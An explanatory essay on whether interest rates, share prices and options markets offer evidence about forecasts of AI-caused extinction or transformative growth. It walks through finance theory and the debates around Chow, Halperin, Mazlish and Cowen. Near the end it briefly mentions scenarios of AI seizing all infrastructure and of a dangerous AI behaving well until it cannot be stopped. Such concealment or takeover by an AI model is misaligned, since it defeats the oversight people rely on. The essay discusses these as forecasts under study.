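# Market prices as evidence for or against predictions of AI-driven harm

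## What market prices measure and how they take in information

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic, a leading AI company, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Peck found in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that investors were mostly unconcerned. Is their lack of concern evidence against the warning?

The idea that market prices might be evidence about AI-driven harm comes from a general view of markets. Traders lose money when they are wrong, so market prices may deserve more trust than speeches or surveys. A commentary in The Japan Times applied this view to AI. It argued that predictions of abundance and of ruin contradict one another, so one should look at investors with "skin in the game", whose beliefs ought to show up in asset prices. Some people go further and argue that if AI were likely to cause great harm, share prices, interest rates or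 insurance premiums would already reflect it. Others answer that markets cannot price such a harm, or that nobody could interpret the price if they did.

An observation is evidence for a forecast if it is more likely when the forecast is true than when it is false, and evidence against it if it is less likely. A dry street in the morning is evidence against rain overnight, but a dry patch under a bridge is not, because it would be dry either way. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Anyone who cites a calm market as evidence against that figure has to believe that the market would probably look different if the danger were that large. A price or price change that is evidence for or against a forecast is a market signal. Whether a given price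 is a signal depends on how much of the relevant knowledge reaches traders, and on what they would want to buy or sell once they had it.

### How knowledge gets into a price

In the classic account, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central planning. The facts a planner would need, he wrote, are scattered among millions of people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, and many concern one time and place, such as a machine standing idle or a ship sailing half empty. He used tin to show how people manage without a planner. If a source of tin fails, the few buyers who know about it bid up the price of what is left, and users of tin all over the world economise or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them have heard what happened. Hayek likened the price system to "a system of telecommunications" in which producers need only watch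 the movement of a few pointers.

Hayek's tin example supports the argument from calm markets in one respect, because a handful of informed people is enough to move the price. But the price would also have risen if somebody had found a new use for tin, and Hayek thought it very significant that users need not know which had happened. Unlike a manufacturer, someone trying to learn about the world from the price of tin needs to know the cause. Hayek also conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position where scientific knowledge is concerned, though he added that choosing them is the hard part. Whether AI systems will escape human control looks more like a scientific question than like news of a half-empty ship, so his argument does not by itself favour traders over researchers.

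Financial economists later gave the idea a testable form. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the information available. This efficient market hypothesis implies that nobody can reliably profit from what is publicly known. Arbitrage, which means trading against a wrong price for profit, is supposed to make it true. If a share sells for $100 and careful readers of the company's accounts conclude that it is worth $110, they buy it, which raises the price until no profit is left. If they conclude that it is worth $90, they can take a short position by borrowing the share and selling it for $100. If the price then falls to $90, they buy the share back, return it and keep $10 less the cost of borrowing. If the price rises to $150 instead, they lose $50.

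Fama found no important evidence against the efficient market hypothesis in tests of past prices or public announcements, and only limited evidence against it where some investors had private information. He also called the hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true. Disagreement among investors does not refute it, he argued, unless some of them consistently make better judgments than those reflected in market prices. Anyone who thinks traders underrate a danger from AI is in effect claiming to judge that danger better than they do, and bears the burden of supporting that claim.

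People inside the AI companies can more easily argue that they know something market prices don't reflect. In *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, Fama (1991) reported that corporate insiders do have information that prices don't fully reflect. Traders could read the Anthropic warnings as soon as they appeared, but couldn't examine the unreleased models that, as Axios pointed out, people in these companies see.

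### Why prices cannot hold everything

A more basic limit comes from the cost of research. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that a market cannot be stable if research costs money and prices reveal all of its results. A trader who had paid for research would do no better than one who simply looked at the price, so traders would stop paying for it. Prices would then contain no information from research, and someone could profit by doing it again.

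Their model shows what happens instead. The return on a risky asset has two parts, one that a trader can learn by paying a cost $c$ and one that nobody can learn. Some traders pay. The rest watch the price and try to infer what the others know, and they can do this only roughly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random. When the price rises, they cannot tell whether somebody has good news or whether fewer units happen to be for sale. Traders go on switching between the two groups until paying for information is worth no more than it costs. As long as both groups exist, the result is

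$$1-\rho^2=\frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n}$$

$\rho^2$ is the squared correlation between the price and the learnable information, so a value of 1 would mean that traders could infer all of that information from the price. $a$ is the traders' aversion to risk, measured in dollars, and $n$ is the variance of the learnable part of the return divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. If the two parts vary equally ($n=1$) and $ac$ is 0.05, then $\rho^2$ is about 0.89. If $n$ is 0.25 and $ac$ is unchanged, $\rho^2$ falls to about 0.58.

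Prices can be nearly efficient where research costs little and gives traders a lot of information. Next quarter's sales of AI chips may be such a case. The chance of an AI catastrophe some years away is unlikely to be one, since even full-time researchers disagree widely about it and can rule out little. Grossman and Stiglitz also found that there is little trading when almost everybody is informed or almost nobody is, because people with the same beliefs have little reason to trade with one another.

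Fama accepted the point about costs. In 1991 he wrote that, in the sensible version of the hypothesis, prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it brings in no more than it costs. He thought it a more serious problem that nobody can test whether a price reflects information properly without a theory of what the price should be. Without such a theory, we can't tell whether a share price stayed the same after a warning about AI because traders think the danger is small, because they haven't thought about it, or because the danger is of a kind that wouldn't affect that price even if they took it seriously.

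### A price is not a probability

The standard theory starts from a person deciding whether to buy one more unit of an asset. Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, a chapter of a finance textbook, derives the price from that choice. Buying means consuming a little less today and a little more later, and the investor goes on buying until the loss and the expected gain are equal. This gives

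$$p=E\left[\beta\,\frac{u'(c_1)}{u'(c_0)}\,x\right]$$

where $x$ is what the asset pays, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the investor's consumption now and later, and $\beta$ is a number a little below 1 that allows for impatience. The term $u'$ is the value of one extra dollar to someone at that level of consumption. In another work, Cochrane, in *Financial Markets and the Real Economy*, explains it as how much happier a person would be to find a dollar in the street, and calls it a measure of hunger. The price is thus an average of the possible payoffs, with each future weighted both by its chance and by how much people would want a dollar in it. With the form of $u$ that economists use most, the fraction in the formula equals $(c_0/c_1)^{\gamma}$. The exponent γ is risk aversion, or how fast an extra dollar loses value to a person as that person grows richer.

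In a small example, people consume $100 each today. Next year there will be either a boom, in which they consume $125, or a slump, in which they consume $80, and everyone agrees that the two are equally likely. γ is 1 and β is 0.96. A claim to $1 in the boom costs 38.4 cents and a claim to $1 in the slump costs 60 cents, because a dollar is worth more to people in a slump. If a dollar were worth the same in both futures, each claim would cost 48 cents. The last column of the table adds a 10% chance of extinction within the year and leaves the boom and the slump at 45% each, with everything else unchanged.

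| The claim pays $1 in | Value of an extra dollar there, relative to today | Price with no risk of extinction | Price with a 10% risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boom | 0.80 | 38.4 cents | 34.6 cents |
| the slump | 1.25 | 60.0 cents | 54.0 cents |
| extinction | 0 | – | 0 cents |
| every future | – | 98.4 cents | 88.6 cents |

A claim that pays a dollar if humanity goes extinct is worth nothing because nobody would be alive to spend the dollar. Its price would be zero even if traders put the chance of extinction at 50%, so a zero price doesn't show that they think extinction is impossible.

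The possibility of extinction does, however, affect the prices of the other claims. The price of the safe claim, which pays in every future, falls by a tenth because in one future out of ten nobody can use its dollar. If real prices reflect any fear of extinction, this arithmetic suggests looking for it in what people will pay for future money in general, rather than in the price of an asset that pays off when the world ends.

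Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2015), most of them at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, turned such weights into a practical tool in *Market-Based Probabilities*. They divide the price of each claim by the sum of all the prices, so that the results add up to one. In the example, this gives the slump a market-based probability of 61%, although every trader thinks it is 50%. Similarly, they note that a household may pay a lot for insurance against a flood or the loss of a job while thinking either very unlikely. They see this weighting as a merit because they want officials to care about bad futures as much as households do, and they grant that the numbers may forecast poorly. It is a drawback for judging a prediction about AI, because adding the 10% risk of extinction leaves the slump at 61% and gives extinction a market-based probability of zero.

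Money can lose its use when people become very rich, as well as when they die. *Market-Based Expectations as a Tool for Policymakers* (Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the value of extra resources falls to zero as well-being grows without limit, and grows without limit as well-being falls towards zero. A future in which AI makes everyone a hundred times richer would therefore also have a very small weight, about a hundredth in the example. A future of severe poverty would have a very large weight, as long as some people were still alive.

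### The instruments

The safe claim in the table is a simple bond, a loan that investors can buy and sell. A bond that repays $100 in a year and costs $96 today has a yield of about 4.2%. If its price rises to $98, the yield falls to about 2%. Bond investors measure changes in yield in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point, so a move from 4.2% to 4.5% is 30 basis points.

Part of a bond's yield only makes up for inflation. If inflation is 2.5%, a yield of 4.2% leaves a real interest rate of about 1.7%. The US government also sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation. After a year in which prices rise by 3%, a $1,000 TIPS repays $1,030 before interest. The yield on TIPS is therefore a real interest rate, which investors can read without estimating inflation. In Cochrane's model, the real rate is high when people are impatient, when they expect to consume much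 more later, or when the future seems safe. A change in the rate could come from any of these, so an observer has to work out which one changed.

A put option lets its holder sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. Someone who pays $2 for the right to sell a share at $80 collects $30 if the share falls to $50, and loses the $2 if it stays above $80. A put on the whole stock market is the closest thing in ordinary trading to insurance against a crash. Because it pays out when people are poorer, it should cost more than the odds of a crash alone would imply. There may be few market prices for options that pay out only after extreme falls. Feldman and colleagues found so little trading in options on extreme outcomes that they had to extrapolate that part of their estimates, the part policymakers care about most.

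### Four kinds of predicted harm

A calm market is much stronger evidence against some forecasts of AI harm than others, depending on who would suffer the loss and who would be left to trade afterwards. A contract that pays out if humanity goes extinct is worthless, because no investor would be alive to use the money. Traders who feared extinction could affect prices only through what they did beforehand, such as saving less or refusing to make thirty-year loans.

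A survivable disaster destroys much wealth or many lives, but people, markets and contracts still exist afterwards. In this case the weights raise the price of a claim that pays out in the disaster, rather than lower it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls from $100 to $20. On the assumptions of the earlier example, a claim to $1 in that event costs 4.8 cents, nearly five times the 1 cent implied by the probability alone. This holds only if the seller of the claim can still pay after the disaster.

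Markets can most easily price losses that fall on particular firms, because a share is a claim on one company's future profits. One investor who spoke to Peck gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a large part of its market value after it released a faulty software update. A 20% chance of a failure that would cost a firm $5 billion should lower the total value of its shares by about $1 billion, or somewhat more if the failure is likely to come in a slump.

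Some of the harm a firm causes falls on people who own no part of it. If a failure has a 20% chance of doing $5 billion of damage to these people, and courts would make the firm pay only $500 million, the expected cost to shareholders is $100 million. The share price can then be accurate and still reflect only a tenth of the expected harm.

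## The argument from low interest rates

If investors took the risk of extinction seriously, the interest rate on ordinary government debt should be high. In the earlier table, a 10% chance of extinction within the year cuts the price of the safe claim from 98.4 cents to 88.6 cents and raises its yield from 1.6% to 12.9%.

In January 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish built a general argument on this logic in an essay, *AGI and the EMH*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every task, and EMH is the efficient market hypothesis. The essay is about transformative AI, which either changes economic growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did or ends humanity. It assumes that the economy grows by 30% a year if the AI is "aligned", meaning that it pursues goals people share, and that everyone dies if it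 is "unaligned".

People have less reason to save in both cases. If they expect to be rich soon, they would rather spend now, while they are still comparatively poor. If they expect to be dead soon, they have no future to save for. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer more, which raises the real interest rate. The argument holds whether growth speeds up gradually or all at once, as long as this happens before the loan falls due.

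But real rates were low. The 30-year US rate was still below zero in March 2022, averaged 0.7% over the year and ended it at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%, so its buyers accepted a loss of purchasing power every year until it matured. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets are badly underestimating it. They thought it reasonable to presume that markets are efficient, in which case people with short timelines should probably lengthen them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes much the same case in an appendix. It adds that a world preparing for such AI would need a great deal of money for chips and electricity, and the demand for loans would also push rates up.

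### From one loan to a formula

The formula behind the argument comes from applying the previous section's pricing rule to a bond that pays exactly $1 a year from now. Suppose at first that consumption never changes and nobody fears extinction. A lender then pays β for the bond. If β is 0.99, the lender pays 99 cents and earns a return, ρ, of about 1%, purely as compensation for waiting.

Now let consumption grow by a fraction $g$ over the year. People will be richer when the bond pays, so they value the extra dollar less, by a factor of $(1+g)^{-\gamma}$, where γ is risk aversion. Finally, let δ be the yearly hazard of extinction. With probability δ nobody is there to spend the dollar, which leaves

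$$p=\beta\,(1+g)^{-\gamma}\,(1-\delta)$$

A bond that costs $p$ and repays $1 earns a rate $r$ such that $1+r=1/p$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln(1+r)=-\ln\beta+\gamma\ln(1+g)-\ln(1-\delta)$$

For small numbers $\ln(1+g)$ is close to $g$ and $-\ln(1-\delta)$ is close to δ, so

$$r\approx\rho+\gamma g+\delta$$

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. The essay counts the chance of death as part of ρ, but a separate term makes it easier to see what extinction contributes. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the real rate is 3%.

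The derivation treats growth as known. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) derive a version for long bonds in which people are unsure how fast AI will make the economy grow. It keeps the terms for impatience, growth and extinction, and adds one that lowers the yield as uncertainty increases, because people save more when they are unsure of the future. The risk of a survivable disaster can lower rates for the same reason. Chow and colleagues accept this and limit their claim about danger to extinction.

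*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), a later academic version of the argument, examines the main families of models that economists use, including ones in which people cannot borrow freely and ones in which each generation lives for a limited time. In all of them, a greater risk of death raises the real interest rate, provided that someone in the market sees it coming. The effect of growth depends more on the model. Growth gives people no reason to save less if they care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, or if a stream of new products keeps an extra dollar as valuable as ever. In some other models, AI speeds up growth and lowers rates, such as the one whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

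The gains from AI might also go to a small elite, leaving most people with no reason to stop saving. Chow and colleagues agree that this would dampen the effect on rates. They reply that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors' views weighted by wealth, so the views of the newly rich would count most, and that an economy could hardly grow by 30% without everyone else gaining too. The same weighting limits how far a minority can move the rate. If people who own a tenth of all wealth believed in a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, and everyone else saw no danger, the average would be 5%, and the formula would add only about half a percentage point to the ten-year rate.

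### What a forecast would add to the rate

With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, an increase in annual growth from 2% to 30% raises the real rate from 3% to 31%. With γ at 2, the real rate rises from 5% to 61%. Real rates had never gone above 5% in the paper's data.

For extinction, a forecast usually comes as a chance $P$ over some number of years $T$, which has to be turned into a yearly figure. If the hazard is the same every year, the chance of surviving all $T$ years is $(1-\delta)^T=1-P$, and the addition to the rate is

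$$-\ln(1-\delta)=\frac{-\ln(1-P)}{T}$$

A 50% chance within ten years gives 0.693 divided by 10, or about 6.9 percentage points. The table also covers a 30-year bond, for which the result depends on whether the danger continues after the tenth year.

| Forecast of extinction | Points added to the 10-year real rate | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% within ten years, same hazard afterwards | 6.9 | 6.9 |
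| 50% within ten years, no danger afterwards | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 10% within ten years, same hazard afterwards | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% within ten years, no danger afterwards | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 10% within thirty years, spread evenly | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A bondholder cares only about the chance that humanity dies out before the bond pays, so a 10% risk adds a third of a percentage point to the yield on a 30-year bond whether the risk is concentrated in the first decade or spread over all three.

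Low real rates are therefore very hard to reconcile with a shared belief among investors that AI will probably transform or end the world within about ten years. They are hardly evidence for or against a modest risk of extinction over a lifetime. Evan Hubinger's estimate from the previous section, a chance of more than 10% within a decade, falls between these two cases. If every investor put the chance at 10%, the ten-year real rate would be about one percentage point higher than otherwise, which is not much in this market. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* that estimates of the underlying real rate in the United States have risen by about that much since 2020. They tested the leading explanations and still called the rise a puzzle.

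### What the forecasts of 2022 implied

Because few people are certain of a single outcome, such as 30% growth or extinction, Chow and colleagues built a model that combines the possibilities. They based the timing of transformative AI on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated when computing power would match that of the human brain. They smoothed her forecast into a yearly chance of 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052, or about 63% over the thirty years. They put the chance that the AI would be unaligned at 15%, the median estimate of the philanthropic FTX Future Fund. Until transformative AI arrives, the economy in the model grows by 1.8% a year.

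With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8%. With Cotra's dates the 30-year rate is 5.9%, about three points higher. The authors then made the dates earlier or later:

| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's dates) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032, same yearly chance afterwards | 6.5 |
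| 50% by 2027, same yearly chance afterwards | 13.0 |

Based on these numbers, the authors said that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years, and that investors also did not expect it as early as Cotra did. As a check, they assumed a 20% chance, which they considered unrealistically high, that the economy would stop growing by 2053. With that assumption, Cotra's dates still raised the rate by 2.1 points.

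Even without AI, the model predicted a rate of 2.8%, well above the actual 1.6%. The paper attributes this gap to the model's simplicity, including its omission of saving for emergencies, and advises readers to focus on the differences between scenarios rather than the level of rates. This is sensible, but it means that inferring a forecast from today's rate requires first knowing what the rate would have been without AI.

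In this model, the chance that the AI is unaligned barely affects the predicted interest rate. Lowering that chance from 15% to zero reduces the rate from 5.9% to 5.8%, and raising it to 100% increases the rate only to 6.3%. This is because rapid growth would make a 30-year bond's payout worth almost as little to its holder as extinction would. After twenty years of 30% growth, people would consume about 190 times as much as before, and with γ at 1, an extra dollar would be worth about a 190th as much to them.

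Low interest rates are evidence against extinction from AI mainly because they are evidence against transformative AI of any kind arriving soon. Without explosive growth, the risk of extinction would raise rates only slightly. Cotra's dates for transformative AI and a 15% chance of unaligned AI imply a chance of extinction of about 9.5% over thirty years, which by the simple formula adds only a third of a percentage point to interest rates. The argument is therefore strong against the view that AI will produce either utopia or death by the mid-2030s. But someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone some decades from now, without an economic boom first, can accept the whole argument and barely change their view.

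### Why not look at share prices?

The shares of chipmakers and software companies are more closely tied to AI than government bonds are, but Chow and colleagues chose interest rates because transformative AI would push them in the same direction whether it was aligned or caused human extinction. Share prices might rise on hopes of aligned AI, but they would fall on fears of extinction, which would make shares worthless. A high share price could therefore reflect hope of aligned AI, little fear of extinction, or some mixture.

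Even if AI poses no danger, its link to share prices is loose. The company that builds transformative AI might not be listed on a stock exchange. OpenAI was not listed when the authors wrote. The company might have promised to give away profits above a certain level, or a government might seize it. They add that faster growth could lower share prices in general by raising the interest rate at which investors discount future profits.

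Under a standard formula, the price of a share whose dividend grows at rate $g$ forever is the next yearly dividend divided by $r-g$. If ρ is 1% and γ is 2, then with growth of 2%, $r$ is 5% and the share costs about 33 times its dividend. With growth of 4%, $r$ is 9% and the share costs only 20 times its dividend, although the company will earn more. If γ is 1, the rise in $r$ cancels out the faster growth and the price stays the same. If γ is below 1, the price rises. Economists disagree about the right value of γ, and therefore even about whether good news about growth should raise the stock market.

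A safe bond avoids most of this because its payments are fixed. A share price can move because expected profits have changed or because investors value future money differently, but the price of a bond that is sure to pay can move only for the second reason. Andrews and Farboodi chose bonds for this reason in their study of AI news. The original argument also covers land and raw materials, which could become very valuable if AI replaced labour but could not replace these resources. But extinction would make them worthless too, and predicting that their value will rise requires a further guess about what AI can substitute for.

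### Do real rates follow growth?

The formula predicts that real rates should be higher when people expect faster growth. Earlier research had often found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and colleagues blamed the way it measured real rates. Most older bonds promise a fixed sum with no adjustment for inflation, so researchers had subtracted an estimate of expected inflation, usually one projected from past inflation. In September 2023, for example, this method would have forecast 3.7% inflation in the United States over the following year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Old government bonds also carried a risk of default unrelated to growth.

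The essay used the yields of inflation-linked bonds instead. It plotted the rate at the end of each year against growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years, with data for the United States since 1999, Britain since 1985, and Australia and Canada since the 1990s. Higher rates were followed by faster growth. Taken literally, the pattern implied that the American ten-year rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 predicted growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, far below 30%. The essay warned against reading it so literally, because the ten-year periods overlap, the four economies tend to move together, and both rates and growth change slowly, so the plots contain far fewer independent observations than plotted points.

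The November 2023 paper has a better test, because it compares rates with what people expected at the time. Chow and colleagues took long-term forecasts of growth and inflation from surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. They compared these with ten-year real rates, measured either from inflation-linked bonds or by subtracting forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds, and adjusted for default risk where they could. In countries and years where forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, the rate on inflation-linked bonds was 0.60 to 0.65 points higher. With ordinary bonds, which gave a much larger but noisier sample, the difference was only 0.19 points.

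They put more trust in changes over time, since a country's level of default risk is hard to measure. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53 across versions of the test. If nothing else influenced the result, this average is an estimate of γ. It is about half the value of 1 used in their model, but a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would still raise the real rate by about 15 points.

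That calculation extrapolates far beyond the data. The paper's main tests excluded cases in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a point between surveys, because the rate data were unreliable at such times, yet the calculation applies the resulting pattern to a change of 28 points. Growth forecasts also explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates, and the correlation does not establish causation. A planned test using announcements of new patents as unexpected good news about growth was unfinished in the November 2023 draft. According to Andrews and Farboodi, a newer version released in June 2026 also finds that real rates at medium horizons are correlated with both expected and realised growth across countries.

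The evidence supports the direction of the growth term and gives a rough idea of its size. It can't show that the relationship holds for growth that no modern economy has experienced. But the predicted effect is so large that even if the relationship were several times weaker, expected growth of 30% would still raise interest rates noticeably.

### Do people who expect to die save less?

There is much less evidence for the extinction term. The paper found practically no research on how real rates respond to the risk of human extinction, partly because nobody has a reliable measure of how that risk has changed over time. The closest evidence it could use was on whether people save less when they expect to die sooner.

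Several studies that Chow and colleagues review suggest that people save and invest less when they expect to die sooner. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found in US survey data that people who were pessimistic about how long they would live saved a smaller share of their income, even after accounting for differences in attitudes to risk, cognitive ability, and social and economic background. Baranov and Kohler (2018) studied a new AIDS treatment in Malawi that greatly lengthened life expectancy and reached some places earlier than others. Savings rose, and families spent more on education. Also in Malawi, Ciancio and colleagues gave more accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about their survival, and those people invested more in farming and livestock. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied carriers of the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around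 60 years. Those who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

The Malawi studies are stronger evidence than the American survey, in which pessimistic people may save less for reasons that no control captures. But all of this research is about one person's death in a world that carries on. If a few people save less, others can lend in their place, so the interest rate may not change, as the authors admit. Decisions about education and livestock also differ from decisions to buy 30-year bonds. The research may understate the effect of extinction in one respect, because a dying person can still save for their children and extinction would remove that motive.

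Fear of nuclear war comes closer, since it threatened everyone at once. The economist Joel Slemrod and several co-authors compared Americans' saving during the Cold War with how likely people thought a nuclear war was. Chow and colleagues described the results in contradictory ways. In the January 2023 essay, they wrote that individuals who saw a higher risk of nuclear conflict saved less. In the November paper, they wrote that a higher perceived risk went with a higher savings rate, both in a 1990 survey of 431 Americans and in national figures over the Cold War. The November paper does report the expected result for one comparison, of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, where saving was lower in countries whose people feared nuclear war more.

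A comparison of nineteen countries that differ in pensions, taxes and age is weak evidence for the mechanism, even if the direction is right. Nuclear war is also an imperfect stand-in for extinction. Many people would probably survive it, and someone who expects to survive might save more, to have something to live on afterwards. The extinction term therefore rests mainly on theory. The theory is simple, and it would be strange if a widespread conviction that everyone would be dead in five years had no effect on saving. No existing study can settle whether a 10% chance over some decades would have the small effect that the formula gives, or none.

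### Halperin's reading in 2026

Halperin restated the argument on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March 2026. The American 30-year real rate was 2.75%, which he called the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range, and nothing like what one would see if investors shared the beliefs of people in San Francisco. He said markets were not pricing in a radical speed-up within five or ten years, and maybe not within twenty. He thought such a speed-up was quite possible in the longer run.

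He also said that growth of 10% or more would certainly push interest rates up a lot, but that growth of 5%, though astounding by American standards, would be hard to detect from them. Long-term rates had already risen by three or four points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because central banks were fighting inflation. An increase in growth from 2% to 5% should add three points if γ is 1, but only about 1.6 if γ is 0.53, so the effect could easily be hard to distinguish from movements of that size. He described the argument as "ruling out that right-tail scenario on a short-time horizon", meaning the most extreme growth happening soon. The 2023 essay he co-wrote went further and also drew conclusions about the next 30 to 50 years.

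The significance of Halperin's 2.75% figure depends heavily on the rate one would expect without AI. The figure almost equals the 2.8% that the 2023 model gives for a world with no chance of transformative AI. But at the end of 2022, the actual rate was 1.6%, 1.2 points below the model's figure. If 1.6% is the right baseline, the rate has since risen by about as much as the model predicts for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Halperin attributes most of the rise to monetary policy, though he thinks AI companies' borrowing to build data centres is probably pushing rates up too.

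In another interview, on *Justified Posteriors*, the hosts pressed Basil Halperin to say how much a given interest rate should change the probability of transformative AI. He would not give a number. He said he would be "pretty surprised and interested" if real rates rose by another percentage point, and that a rate above 10% would mean growth was "going bananas". But he described the argument as a sanity check on the very shortest timelines, and said his own forecast came mostly from other evidence, such as the trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete.

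That forecast was a 10% to 15% chance of things "getting really crazy" before 2030, and a 50% to 80% chance of transformative AI between 2035 and 2050. Halperin stressed that such numbers are very uncertain. Even the low ends of these ranges add up to about 60% by 2050, roughly what Cotra's dates imply. If every investor agreed with Halperin, his 2023 model would put the 30-year real rate about three percentage points above its level without AI.

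## The argument that people who fear AI should bet on it

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, argues that people who expect AI to do enormous damage should in some way be short the market, so that they gain when prices fall. Hardly any of them seem to be, and Cowen suspects that they don't quite believe their own forecast. His argument concerns how these people invest their own money, whereas interest rates reflect the beliefs of everyone who lends or borrows.

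In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), Cowen put the challenge to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. He listed ten replies he hears from them, including that they don't know how to short the market, that they don't know when the world will end, and that they would have no use for money if it did. He called the replies "first-order wrong" because people use them to dismiss the question without further thought. He left most of the refutations to the reader.

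Cowen gave the best version of the challenge in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. He argued that a worried person should keep their ordinary investments and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are far "out of the money", which pay only after a severe fall in prices. Cowen thinks that most bad scenarios include a period of great alarm before the end, when the holder could sell the puts at a large profit. If the alarm never comes, the person has spent the money on insurance that turned out to be a mistake. The buyer of a put can lose no more than the purchase price, unlike someone who takes a direct short position.

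### Sincerity and truth

Cowen makes two claims in his posts: that people who say they fear AI don't believe it, and that their predictions are false. Their failure to buy put options is weak evidence of insincerity, since plenty of people who fear a stock market crash have never traded an option. It is much weaker evidence that their predictions are false, just as a doctor's smoking is little evidence that smoking is safe.

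Cowen suggests that people who fear AI don't bet on it because they sense, deep down, that "it really won't be that bad after all". This conflates whether they believe their warnings with whether the warnings are true. If he is right about their feelings, anyone who came to fear AI because they trusted these people should trust them less, but the arguments and experiments behind the warnings would be as good or bad as before.

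The advice to buy puts is also hard to reconcile with using market prices as evidence. Some people who fear AI say that markets are bad at pricing unusual long-term risks, and Marginal Revolution answers that this gives them even more reason to buy. That is correct, because puts are underpriced if the market underrates the danger. But their failure to buy puts doesn't show that the puts were fairly priced. One can conclude from it that AI is safe only by assuming that the market price was right.

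Cowen also has an argument about whether the predictions are true, which would still apply if everyone worried about AI bought puts. He wrote in 2024 that market prices offer "zero support" for predictions of doom, which he found embarrassing for a community that likes prediction markets. This is the same argument from calm markets, and it depends on whether prices would look different if the danger were real.

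### A boom, or nobody left to collect

The journalist Tom Chivers objected that Cowen was almost deliberately missing the point. Chivers's median expectation is that AI boosts the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also sees a real risk that AI kills everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless.

Cowen's combination of ordinary shares and a few puts would make money in a boom, since the shares would gain far more than the puts cost. In the case of extinction, it would make money only if prices fell first and left time to sell. Cowen acknowledged this in 2024, writing that his argument requires prices to fall at some point, once people recognise that the end of the world may be coming. He and Chivers therefore disagree less about finance than about what the months or years before an AI catastrophe would look like.

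Another critic said on Twitter that there would be no such warning, because AIs will already control all the infrastructure by the time any humans start to worry. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen replied that the critic is a human who is already worried. He finds it odd that someone who sees the problem coming would assume that other people and the markets won't, even as cyber incidents and other trouble multiply in public.

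He had made this reply more fully in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), after a debate at a conference in Berkeley. If prices never fall in advance, he argued, then twenty more years of events and arguments will fail to persuade even a few more investors. He asked why, in that case, anyone should hold the view now.

This question is hard for someone who expects two decades of mounting incidents, but easier for someone who expects the end of the world within a few years or who thinks a dangerous AI would behave well until it could no longer be stopped. On that view, the evidence will look reassuring until then, and the case for worry rests on theoretical arguments that most investors have not heard or have not accepted. Warnings can also spread widely without worrying investors, as those from Anthropic's researchers did in September 2026. Even investors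 who are persuaded may see no profit in correcting the price.

An essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon discusses Cowen's question and at first agrees with him, arguing that people who expect others to come round to their view can profit by betting early. But it ends by conceding that someone who expects a sudden end, at a time and in a way that nobody can foresee, has almost nothing to bet on. It also calls such a belief unfalsifiable. Share prices can't disprove it, but researchers could still test parts of it, for instance by checking whether AI systems behave differently when nothing indicates that they are being watched.

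### Why many of the worried own AI shares

Many people who fear AI have bet on stocks rising rather than falling. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well. Some recommend call options on the whole stock market, which pay only if it rises a lot. He says they believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that this carries a real chance of extinction. The first half of that view matters most to an investor, so the opposing market position is that AI is a bubble.

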